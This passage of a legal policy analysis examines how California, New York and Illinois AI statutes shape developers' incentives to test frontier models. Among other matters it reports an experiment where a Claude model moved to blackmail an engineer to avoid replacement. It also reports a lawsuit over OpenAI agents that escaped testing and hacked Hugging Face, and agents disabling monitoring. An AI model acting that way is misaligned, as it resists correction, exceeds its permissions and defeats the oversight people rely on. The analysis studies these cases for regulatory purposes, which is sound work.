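| EU AI Act and Code | "Significant impact" | Cyber offence generally | No express limit | Loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies |

### Pathways and body counts

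Testers measure whether a model can do something, such as troubleshoot a laboratory procedure or break into a network, and someone then judges how much harm could follow, since no evaluation can measure deaths directly. A statute's casualty threshold matters only for that judgement. When California's legislators cut the threshold from 100 to 50, they probably didn't lead developers to add any evaluations, because a pathogen that could kill 51 people could usually kill 101. In the same weeks, they replaced "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" with wording that covers only attacks a model carries out more or less by itself. That change removed the statutory reason for tests in which human hackers work with a model's help.

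The casualty threshold matters for harms close to it. By the usual count, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14 people and severely injured about 50 others. An attack of that size would meet the threshold in SB 53 but not the one in the first version of the RAISE Act. Even so, a developer would test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons in much the same way under either law.

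A test for loss of control can involve far less harm than the law's figure of 50 deaths. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an experiment in which researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model showed an intent to blackmail the engineer. The experiment involved only one fictional engineer, but extortion and evading control are both on SB 53's list, so a developer has a reason to run such an experiment and explain the result.

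A harm pathway listed in the statute is also more likely to get its own threshold and testers. This may be why Anthropic's compliance framework covers more threats than the thresholds in its voluntary policy do.

Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must both meet the size requirement and follow a listed pathway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these as alternatives. A company that relied on this summary would have to treat any model likely to evade its user's control as a catastrophic risk, even if nobody could be hurt. The statute also requires a plausible route from the evasion to mass harm.

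### SB 53 phrase by phrase

The definition in SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", whereas the March 2024 version of SB 1047 referred to a capability. To test for a capability, a tester removes the model's safeguards and sees what it can do. Risk also depends on the safeguards, so a company can accept that its model has a dangerous capability and still conclude that the risk is immaterial if its safeguards work. It then has to test the safeguards too, for instance by paying people to get round them. SB 53 does not specify the probability at which a risk becomes material.

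The risk can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A thief who copies the stored weights gets a model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Including storage therefore gives a developer a reason to hire people to try to steal the weights, and to consider what a thief could do with the model.

SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with weapons, which suggests comparing a model with specialists. A company can do this without recruiting novices, by putting the same questions to the model and the specialists and having other specialists grade the answers. This is cheaper than an uplift study, but it can overstate or understate the risk. A model may match the specialists' answers and still leave a beginner unable to do the work, while a model that falls short of any expert may get a beginner through by answering small questions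 for weeks. Gluck calls the phrase a lower bar than the first RAISE Act's requirement that a model cause or "materially enable" the harm. That seems doubtful, because SB 53 also requires a material contribution to the harm. "Expert-level" is an additional condition, and it excludes useful help below that level.

The list also omits conventional attacks. If a model helped someone sabotage a dam or a chemical plant, hundreds of people could die without anyone making or releasing a listed weapon. SB 1047's catch-all could have covered such an attack.

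**Cyberattacks and crimes.** SB 53 counts these harms only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". To test for this, a developer can run the model as an agent on a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, and record how far it gets alone. On its face, the phrase excludes attacks by a human hacker whom the model helps. Suppose a moderately skilled hacker succeeds in 20 attacks out of 100, the model alone in 5, and the two together in 60. SB 53 gives the developer a reason to measure only the model's 5, although the hacker with the model is the greatest danger. The final text of SB 1047 would have covered some of this help, because it included a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure.

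The wording has also become stricter about small amounts of human help. The first print of New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, said "limited human intervention", and the version that passed said "no meaningful human intervention". SB 53 went through a similar change. Testers often give an agent a hint when it gets stuck. Under "limited", a run with two or three hints still counts as evidence of the danger, but under "no meaningful", a company could set aside any run in which a hint proved decisive. Read literally, the new phrase also excludes an attack that a criminal supervises closely, because that supervision is meaningful human intervention, although the drafters presumably meant supervision by somebody responsible.

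The clause on crimes lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. The July draft had covered a wider class, any "serious or violent felony". Neither version covers honest mistakes. If a model that managed drug doses in a hospital chain killed 60 patients through an error, it would not have committed murder or evaded anyone's control. SB 1047 came closer to covering such a case, because it included conduct that would be criminal due to recklessness or gross negligence. The enacted laws give a developer little reason to test how reliable its model is in dangerous jobs.

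**Loss of control.** To cover a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a developer needs to test whether the model hides its actions from monitoring, copies its own weights or keeps going after being told to stop. Because the phrase includes users, the developer should also test the agents it sells, in conditions like its customers'. The first version of the RAISE Act did not list loss of control as a route to critical harm, and it required developers to describe how they tested for it only where evading control would increase the risk of a weapon or a crime.

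**Single incident.** The deaths or damage must arise from "a single incident", a term that SB 53 does not define. A self-spreading program that wrecks thousands of networks in a day is probably one incident. A gang that uses a model to defraud 20,000 small businesses of $60,000 each takes $1.2 billion, but probably in 20,000 incidents. The bill's July version, which said "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", would have covered the gang. Neither version covers 20,000 unrelated fraudsters, or a chatbot that contributes to many separate suicides. Tests for spread-out harm would differ from the usual ones and might measure how cheaply a model can repeat the same small fraud, but the enacted wording gives developers no reason to run them.

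SB 53 counts damage to tangible and intangible property but excludes lost share value. The exclusion is easy to defend, because without it an embarrassing but harmless failure could count as a catastrophe. A company worth $100 billion loses $1 billion whenever its shares fall by one per cent. But the exclusion also leaves out some real dangers. If an attack costs its victims $400 million in stolen money and wrecked equipment, and lowers the value of their shares by $5 billion, only the $400 million counts. A false news campaign that crashes the stock market may not count at all, in which case a developer need not test whether its model could run one. The first RAISE Act referred to "damages to rights in money or property" and had no such exclusion.

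The "lawful activity of the federal government" is also outside the definition, which spares developers from assessing military uses under state law.

### What would have happened without the model

The rest of the definition deals with causation. A dangerous answer from a model matters less if anyone could have found the same information in a library, and a law has to specify how much less.

SB 1047 first applied this exemption to every kind of harm, so a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that stabbed people, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee therefore limited the exemption to publicly accessible information. It called the new wording imperfect too, partly because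 the wording didn't account for the possibility that information online had itself come from another advanced AI.

These exclusions help determine the design of an uplift study, in which researchers must decide who takes part, what the control group may use and how large a difference counts. If the law disregards whatever people could have obtained anyway, it effectively specifies what the control group may use.

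The final text of SB 1047 excluded information that was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The natural control group was therefore ordinary people with access to any AI model the bill did not cover, which in 2024 included almost every chatbot on the market. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from sources other than foundation models, a class that includes chatbots of every size. Its control group therefore gets search engines and libraries but no AI. SB 53 also drops the reference to an ordinary person, so a company could argue that information is public if a skilled librarian can find it.

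A control group without AI is hard to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and people publish many pages written by chatbots. Researchers can switch off the answers or use a search tool that lacks them, but they can't easily remove the pages. The statute also leaves unclear whether a foundation model counts as the source of a page that a model wrote and a person posted.

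To apply the phrase "substantially similar form", researchers need a smaller test alongside the main study, in which they take the model's answer and look for the same material without AI. The exclusion applies if they find it in one manual, but probably not if they have to assemble it from 40 papers. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on this difference when it argued that a search engine can point someone towards information, while a frontier model can combine it and guide the person through the work. The same analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training obtained worrying biological advice from chatbots within an hour. The exercise had no control group, so we can't tell from it how much the chatbots added.

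The exclusion applies only to information. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, and SB 53 does not specify a comparison for judging that contribution. A company could read the phrase as referring to the difference its model makes given that other models already exist, while a prosecutor could read it as covering any help that was more than trivial, whoever else might have given it. The prosecutor's reading fits the rest of the definition better. The legislature ruled out other models as a source of public information, so it probably did not intend their availability to matter under "materially contribute".

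The first RAISE Act had a more elaborate test for harm that a human inflicted with a model's help. It required that the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, that the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The requirement about prevention would have encouraged useful experiments, because a developer would have needed to compare its safeguards with the alternatives. But the "probable consequence" requirement might have undermined the others, because mass murder is rarely a probable consequence of releasing a product. A developer could therefore have argued that its model's help to terrorists hardly ever counted. New York removed this test when it adopted California's text.

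SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A developer can test this by running the combined system with its own model and then with a much weaker one. If a hacking tool succeeds 40 times in 100 with the frontier model and 38 times with the weak one, its success depends little on the frontier model.

### One study, two findings

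In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 240 volunteers with basic science training to four groups of 60. They give them two days to plan a harmless laboratory project that needs skills similar to those for a dangerous one. All four groups may use a search engine without AI answers. Specialists who don't know which group a plan came from mark it as a pass or a fail.

| Additional help | Passes out of 60 | Pass rate |
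|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20% |
| An older model that anyone can download | 27 | 45% |
| The new model, without safeguards | 30 | 50% |
| A human specialist on call | 42 | 70% |

Suppose the developer's framework treats a doubling of the pass rate as a material contribution. Against search alone, the new model multiplies the rate by 2.5. The difference is 30 percentage points, and the usual formula gives the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence:

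1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.2 × 0.8/60) = 0.16

The true difference is probably between 14 and 46 points, so the developer has to report a material contribution. Compared with the older model, the new one multiplies the pass rate by only 1.1. The difference is 5 points, with a range from −13 to 23, so the developer can report that it found no material contribution. Both comparisons use the same volunteers, the same task and the same results for the new model.

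SB 53's exclusion suggests comparing the new model with search alone. SB 1047's would have allowed a comparison with the older model, provided the older model fell below the bill's thresholds. The new model's group did 20 points worse than the group with a human specialist, with a range from −37 to −3, so the developer could argue that the model's help is not "expert-level", as SB 53 requires. It could then report that its model more than doubles a beginner's chance of success but poses no catastrophic risk through the weapons pathway.

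There is a reasonable case for comparing a new model with older ones. If people can already download a model that gives them a 45 per cent pass rate, withholding the new one prevents little. But if every developer makes only this comparison, year after year, the test can miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose the pass rate is 20 per cent with search alone, and successive models raise it to 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent. No model doubles the previous rate, so none makes a material contribution, even though the last triples the rate for search alone. A drafter could require both comparisons, which in the invented study would require one more group of 60 people.

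Whether a study finds uplift also depends on its size. With 10 people in each group and the same pass rates, the estimated difference between the new model and search alone would range from about −10 to 70 points, and the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic's 2025 study had eight to ten people in each group, although it compared scores, which provide more information per person than pass/fail results. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between two models. None of the state definitions sets a minimum study size, so a company that would rather not find uplift can run a small study.

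### Narrow and broad definitions

One argument for a narrow definition is that few specialists can judge whether a model's advice on weapons would work, and a company that has to look for every conceivable harm may look for each of them badly. A short list also lets outsiders see at once if a developer has skipped an item. It is fairer to the company too, since nobody can design a test for "other grave harms" or know when the testing is finished.

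Governor Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the first RAISE Act, complaining in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her complaint was about the act's obligations in general. It has less force against the definition of harm, which had a casualty figure, two routes and a detailed causation test. California's replacement is more specific about crimes, but it leaves "expert-level", "meaningful" and "incident" undefined. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it. She may have cared at least as much about having the same rules in both states as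 about having clearer ones.

The case for a broad definition is that legislators chose the pathways in 2024 and 2025 from the dangers people were discussing then. Developers already do little searching for risks that nobody has named, and a closed list gives them no reason to start. A gap in the list can also last for years, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations under SB 53 need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

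The argument from certainty supports dropping a catch-all, but not most of the other cuts California made in 2025. "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" is both broader and clearer than the phrase that replaced it, because nobody has to decide what counts as meaningful human oversight. "Scheme, or course of conduct" would have covered the gang of fraudsters without making the law much vaguer. A drafter who wants developers to test how much a model helps human hackers, or how easily it can repeat a small crime, can restore either phrase and keep the closed list.

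A company's tolerance for uncertainty also depends on how the law uses the definition. SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so under its catch-all a company could have broken the law by releasing a model with a danger that nobody had named. SB 53 has no such ban, so a catch-all there would mainly have required large developers to explain how they look for other dangers of similar size. That is close to what companies that signed the EU's Code have already agreed to do.

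## Choosing what a developer must know to be at fault

A developer can work out from the definition of harm which dangers to test for. The knowledge standard, which is the state of mind or degree of care that decides whether a company is legally at fault, determines the legal consequences of not testing. If a company is at fault only for dangers it knew about, any test can create a liability by revealing one. Skipping the test doesn't protect the company if it is also at fault for dangers that a careful company would have found.

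### From actual knowledge to strict liability

Imagine that a company releases a model without testing whether it can help people make nerve agents. A group then uses the model to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people with it.

Under an actual-knowledge standard, a company is at fault only if someone can prove that it knew what its model could do, and a company that never tested the model probably didn't know. Courts limit this defence through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. The US Supreme Court set two demanding conditions for the doctrine in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The person must have believed that the fact was highly probable and must have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that puts the chance of danger at one in ten and never orders the test would probably meet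 neither condition.

Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk. The company only has to know that the model may well be dangerous. An email from a staff chemist warning managers about nerve agents might be enough to show that it knew. Some courts also count it as reckless to ignore a danger so obvious that anyone would have noticed it.

Under a should-have-known standard, the law treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable company in its position would have found out. If other frontier developers test whether their models can help make chemical weapons, a court is likely to decide that a developer that didn't run those tests should have known what they would have shown.

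Reasonable care is a standard for conduct. A company is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that care includes looking for dangers. In the nerve-agent case, this standard leads to the same result as a "should have known" standard. The two can differ once a company has found a danger, because a company that knows about the danger may still have taken reasonable care if its safeguards were good enough.

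Under strict liability, even a careful developer is responsible for the harm. One that ran every known test and missed the danger pays as much as one that ran none.

### The standards in SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53

SB 1047 initially required "reasonable assurance", a phrase auditors use for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. A developer whose tests were inconclusive would have struggled to meet this standard, however hard it had tried.

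In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care was also the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. A developer could now meet the standard by running the tests a careful company would run, even if some doubt remained. The bill still banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The amendments also let developers choose specific tests before deployment instead of before training, since testers often learn what to test as they go.

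The amended bill also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the developer's investigation of risks and the quality of its safety protocol. The investigation factor would have helped prevent deliberate ignorance, because a prosecutor could have used a failure to investigate as evidence of fault. But the Attorney General would have had trouble acting on that evidence before a disaster. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, courts could have imposed most fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

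The RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Legislature in March 2025 (*A. 6453*), used several standards for what a developer must know. It banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever the developer knew. It banned false statements only if the developer made them "knowingly". The deadline for reporting an incident ran from when the developer learned of it, or learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it had happened.

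The Future of Privacy Forum classed New York's ban on unreasonable risks as strict liability, which is probably an overstatement. Strict liability depends on whether harm occurred, while the ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable at release. The drafters didn't specify whose knowledge a court should use to judge that. If a court considered only what a careful developer could have known at the time, the ban would be close to a negligence rule. If it also considered what people discovered later, the ban would be close to strict liability. Adding "that the developer knew or should have known of" would have settled the question. It never arose because Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the removal perhaps the most significant change to the act.

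SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". A risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it, so the phrase resembles a "should have known" standard. But the definition determines what a framework must cover, not whether a developer may release a model.

A developer can violate most of the duties in SB 53 without knowing it. Under the penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or to comply with its own framework, whether or not it meant to. A company therefore breaks the law whether its staff forget a promised test or its managers cancel it, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. This gives companies a reason to promise fewer tests or to describe them vaguely.

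SB 53 is more lenient about what companies say. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this exception among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. A statement must meet both conditions. If a company announces, without ever checking, that its model cannot help with nerve agents, its executives may believe the claim, but the belief is hardly reasonable. If the company ran one short multiple-choice test and reported that it "found no evidence" of danger, the statement would be true, but a court would have to decide whether it misled people about how thoroughly the company had tested.

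One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, worried that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether. Companies could avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, but large developers have to discuss it in their transparency reports.

Ordinary negligence law also still applies. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, and the legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The nerve agent's victims could therefore sue and argue that a careful developer would have tested. New York's amended act expressly allows a large developer to respond that another person or factor caused the harm.

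| Clause | Closest standard | Position of a developer that never tested |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024: "reasonable assurance" | Stricter than reasonable care | Has no basis for the assurance |
| SB 1047, final text: "reasonable care" | Reasonable care | The failure to investigate is evidence of fault |
| First RAISE Act: "unreasonable risk" | Reasonable care or strict liability, depending on the reading | Could not rely on its ignorance if a careful developer would have tested |
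| SB 53: framework and documents | Strict liability | At fault if its framework promised the test |
| SB 53: public statements | Good faith and reasonableness | Can hardly defend a confident claim of safety |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Recklessness | Often has a defence |

### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois SB 3444, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is a separate bill from SB 315. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release. As reported, victims could therefore no longer sue such a developer for negligence. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, which cites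 Wired.

The bill requires the protocol to include a high-level summary of the developer's testing procedures, but it does not require any particular test. A developer could therefore publish a thin protocol, follow it and keep the liability shield. Recklessness depends largely on what the developer was aware of, so a thin protocol would also help the developer avoid being reckless.

The publishing conditions do not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it has already evaluated. Testing the new model is the best way to discover such a difference. The word "reasonably" gives a court some room to reject a careless guess. The developer also could not justify a long series of untested models by comparing each with the last, because it must compare the new model with one it has evaluated.

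The shield applies only to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore be immune if its negligence contributed to 100 deaths, even though victims' families could sue under ordinary law if it contributed to 99.

Another clause appears broader than the drafters could have intended. A developer with a suitable protocol is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection if it agrees to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. That subsection also bans intentional and reckless harm, so a developer could argue that signing the Code meant it had complied with the ban too, though a court would probably reject the argument.

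SB 3444 has not become law. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February, and the Senate extended its committee deadline three times, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where bills that miss their deadlines usually end up. Unless legislators revive it, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

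### What it costs not to look

A simplified example shows how much the choice of standard can matter. A developer must decide whether to test a model for one danger. The test costs $1 million and always gives the right answer. The model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case fixing it would cost $20 million. If the developer leaves the danger unfixed, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damages.

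A developer that tests pays for the test and, one time in ten, for the fix:

$1 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $3 million

It will fix any danger it finds, because leaving a known danger alone would expose it to an expected $200 million in damages under every standard. If it does not test, the expected damages are:

0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $20 million

The knowledge standard decides whether the developer or the victims bear that $20 million.

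| Standard | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Developer's expected cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | $3 million | $0 |
| Recklessness | $3 million | $0 to $20 million, depending on what it was aware of |
| Should have known, or reasonable care | $3 million | $20 million |
| Strict liability | $3 million | $20 million |

Testing is worth $17 million to the developer and the public together, but if liability requires actual knowledge, the developer still saves $3 million by not testing. The damages in the example are just large enough to qualify for the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, so a developer that avoided recklessness would also pay nothing under that bill.

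In practice, no standard is certain to make a developer pay. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to the model, or a court may find that a reasonable company would not have tested. Testing is cheaper if the developer would have to pay in more than 15 per cent of the cases where harm occurs, because 15 per cent of $20 million is $3 million, the cost of testing.

The calculation omits the developer's reputation, which can matter more than the law. An untested model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so testing pays for any developer that would lose more than $150 million if one happened. A leading company would probably lose far more than that in sales, so it has good reason to test even under an actual-knowledge standard. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose $150 million, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to test unless the law also requires it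 to carry insurance.

Concern about reputation can also discourage testing. If a dangerous result led to safeguards and bad publicity that cost the developer $100 million in sales, the expected cost of testing would rise from $3 million to $13 million. That is still less than paying the full $20 million, but testing would save the developer money only if it expected to be held liable more than 65 per cent of the time.

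Other people may also find the danger. Outside researchers probe released models, users post their discoveries online, and employees can report concerns. Once they tell the developer, it has actual knowledge and must act. But this may not give the developer enough reason to test. Even if outsiders were certain to find the danger before any harm occurred, waiting for them would cost the developer only $2 million in expected fixes, less than the $3 million it would spend by testing. Testing would save money only if a late fix cost more than an early one. For example, if withdrawing a model that customers already relied on cost $60 million, the developer would do better to test as long as outsiders had more than an even chance of finding the danger.

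The example also assumes a perfect test. Under "reasonable care", a court deciding whether a company tested enough will naturally look at what other companies do. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described SB 1047's standard as including adherence to safety standards from NIST, the federal standards agency. Suppose the customary test costs $1 million and finds only half of dangerous models, while a better test costs $4 million and finds them all. If courts accept the customary test as reasonable care, the developer's expected costs are:

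Customary test: $1 million + 0.05 × $20 million = $2 million

Better test: $4 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $6 million

The developer will choose the customary test. Under strict liability, it would also pay for harm from dangers the test missed, which adds 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $10 million. The customary test would then cost $12 million, and the developer would choose the better test.

Courts can find a defendant negligent even if it followed industry custom. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, held the owners liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise hold a developer liable for not running an inexpensive and effective AI evaluation that nobody used. But victims would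 have to persuade the court that the test was worth running, probably with evidence that only developers have.

### Chemicals and children's data

Two older American laws show what can happen when an obligation depends on knowledge that nobody has to acquire.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency require companies to test a chemical, but only if the agency first showed that existing data were inadequate. It also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities with substantial exposure. Showing risk required some of the evidence that the tests would have provided. The agency then had to write a formal regulation each time, which could take years. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals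 on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

Manufacturers of new chemicals had to submit the safety data they possessed but did not have to generate any. Only about 15 per cent of their notices contained health or safety test data. A company that ran a study and found a substantial risk had to report it immediately, so a voluntary study could easily make its position worse.

Congress amended the law in 2016. The agency can now order tests when it needs data to evaluate a chemical or decide which chemicals to evaluate first, without finding a risk beforehand. It must also rule on each new chemical before manufacture begins, and restrict any that it has too little information to judge. A manufacturer that doesn't know whether its product is safe may therefore have to delay it or accept limits on its use.

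SB 53 gives no state agency the power to order a test. A drafter could still borrow the other half of the 2016 repair by having the statute presume that an untested model is dangerous until the developer shows otherwise. Anthropic applied the same logic when it adopted precautionary safeguards in May 2025.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers sites directed at children, and other sites only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. A general site that never asks for ages seldom knows this, and the Federal Trade Commission has advised these sites that they need not investigate users' ages. Asking could bring new duties and drive users away, so many sites had good reason not to ask, or to accept whatever birth date a child typed in.

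Regulators have sometimes used a company's own words to show what it knew. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and New York's Attorney General. YouTube had promoted itself to toy companies as a leading way to reach children, while telling an advertising firm that it had no users under 13. Regulators will have this kind of evidence only if a company has been careless or boastful in what it says.

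California's consumer privacy law partly fixes this by treating a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it. A federal bill known as COPPA 2.0 would have gone further by adding knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The Senate passed the bill in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House never passed it.

Defenders of the actual-knowledge rule reply that a broader standard would push websites to check everyone's age, and so to collect more personal information from adults and children. This objection is serious in privacy law but has little force against testing AI models, because developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities without collecting their users' documents, though testing does cost money and create some sensitive results.

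A reporting duty can also reward ignorance even if the law doesn't mention what a company knows. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), considers a law under which a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

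SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Its freedom to skip assessments is limited because its framework must cover risks from internal use, but the developer decides how demanding the framework is.

Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for assessments, and suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a company to look for problems, and SB 53 already exempts the internal-use summaries from public-records requests. But that exemption does not prevent the Attorney General from using the summaries against the company.

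### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. These laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53's penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports for the Associated Press that Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct.

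The two laws have different knowledge standards. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, only that its statement was likely to mislead the public. Public nuisance can be harder to prove. When California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, the courts looked for proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. This may explain why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

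Bonta's allegations about what OpenAI knew fall at several points on the scale. He alleges that OpenAI actually knew the models were dangerous and unpredictable, and points out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment, which suggests recklessness if it ignored them and negligence if it missed them. He calls the attack itself "entirely foreseeable", which matches a "should have known" standard. He does not allege that OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, and OpenAI says it found out days later from Hugging Face.

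Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also relies on an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He cites a research report, published a month later, finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said the steps OpenAI had taken since the incident included publishing detailed technical reports.

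A cautious lawyer could conclude from this case that a developer should study its models less, or at least publish less. The state might have had less to quote if OpenAI had never investigated how its agents evade monitoring. Bonta also complains that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while experimenting with its models, which testers do routinely. If courts treated removing protections as a fault in itself, developers would have reason to test with safeguards on, and would learn less about the worst their models can do.

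The state objects to how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them. Bonta alleges that the company removed the protections in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight", after assuring the public that it kept strict control. A developer could meet that objection by containing its tests better and describing them accurately, without running fewer of them.

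OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret by staying silent, either. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, and Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas. He accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, saying that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He treats this as a further reason to act.

The reply is convincing for tests for failures that could harm outsiders, because someone else is likely to discover those failures. It is weaker for voluntary research on problems that nobody outside the company would notice, such as agents disabling their own monitoring. A developer that never does such research has less to hand over under subpoena. The case is too recent to show whether companies will respond by publishing less.

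A drafter who wants to protect such research could borrow from aviation. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI statute could likewise prevent the state from using a developer's test result to prove what the developer knew, if the developer reported the result promptly and dealt with the danger. A developer that found a danger and released the model without fixing it would lose the protection.

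## Choosing when the duty to assess begins

Even careful testing can happen too late. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives those six weeks as an example of internal use that rules about release may miss. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic set aside 24 hours, a length it chose itself, to test the model's alignment before wide internal use.

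A statute can require an assessment before training, during training, at first internal use, at release, after a substantial change or at fixed intervals. Testers have less to examine if the duty begins early, but if it begins late, people may use or steal a dangerous model before anyone has assessed it.

### Starting before release

An assessment made before training is a forecast based on smaller models, because the model itself does not exist yet. It can still help a company decide how well to guard the weights, which a thief can take as soon as they exist.

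During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can run automated tests on them. These tests may reveal an ability that appeared sooner than expected, but they tend to understate what the finished model can do, because later fine-tuning and better tools add skills. Companies that sign the EU's Code agree to run lighter evaluations at points they choose, such as a given amount of compute or a stage of development.

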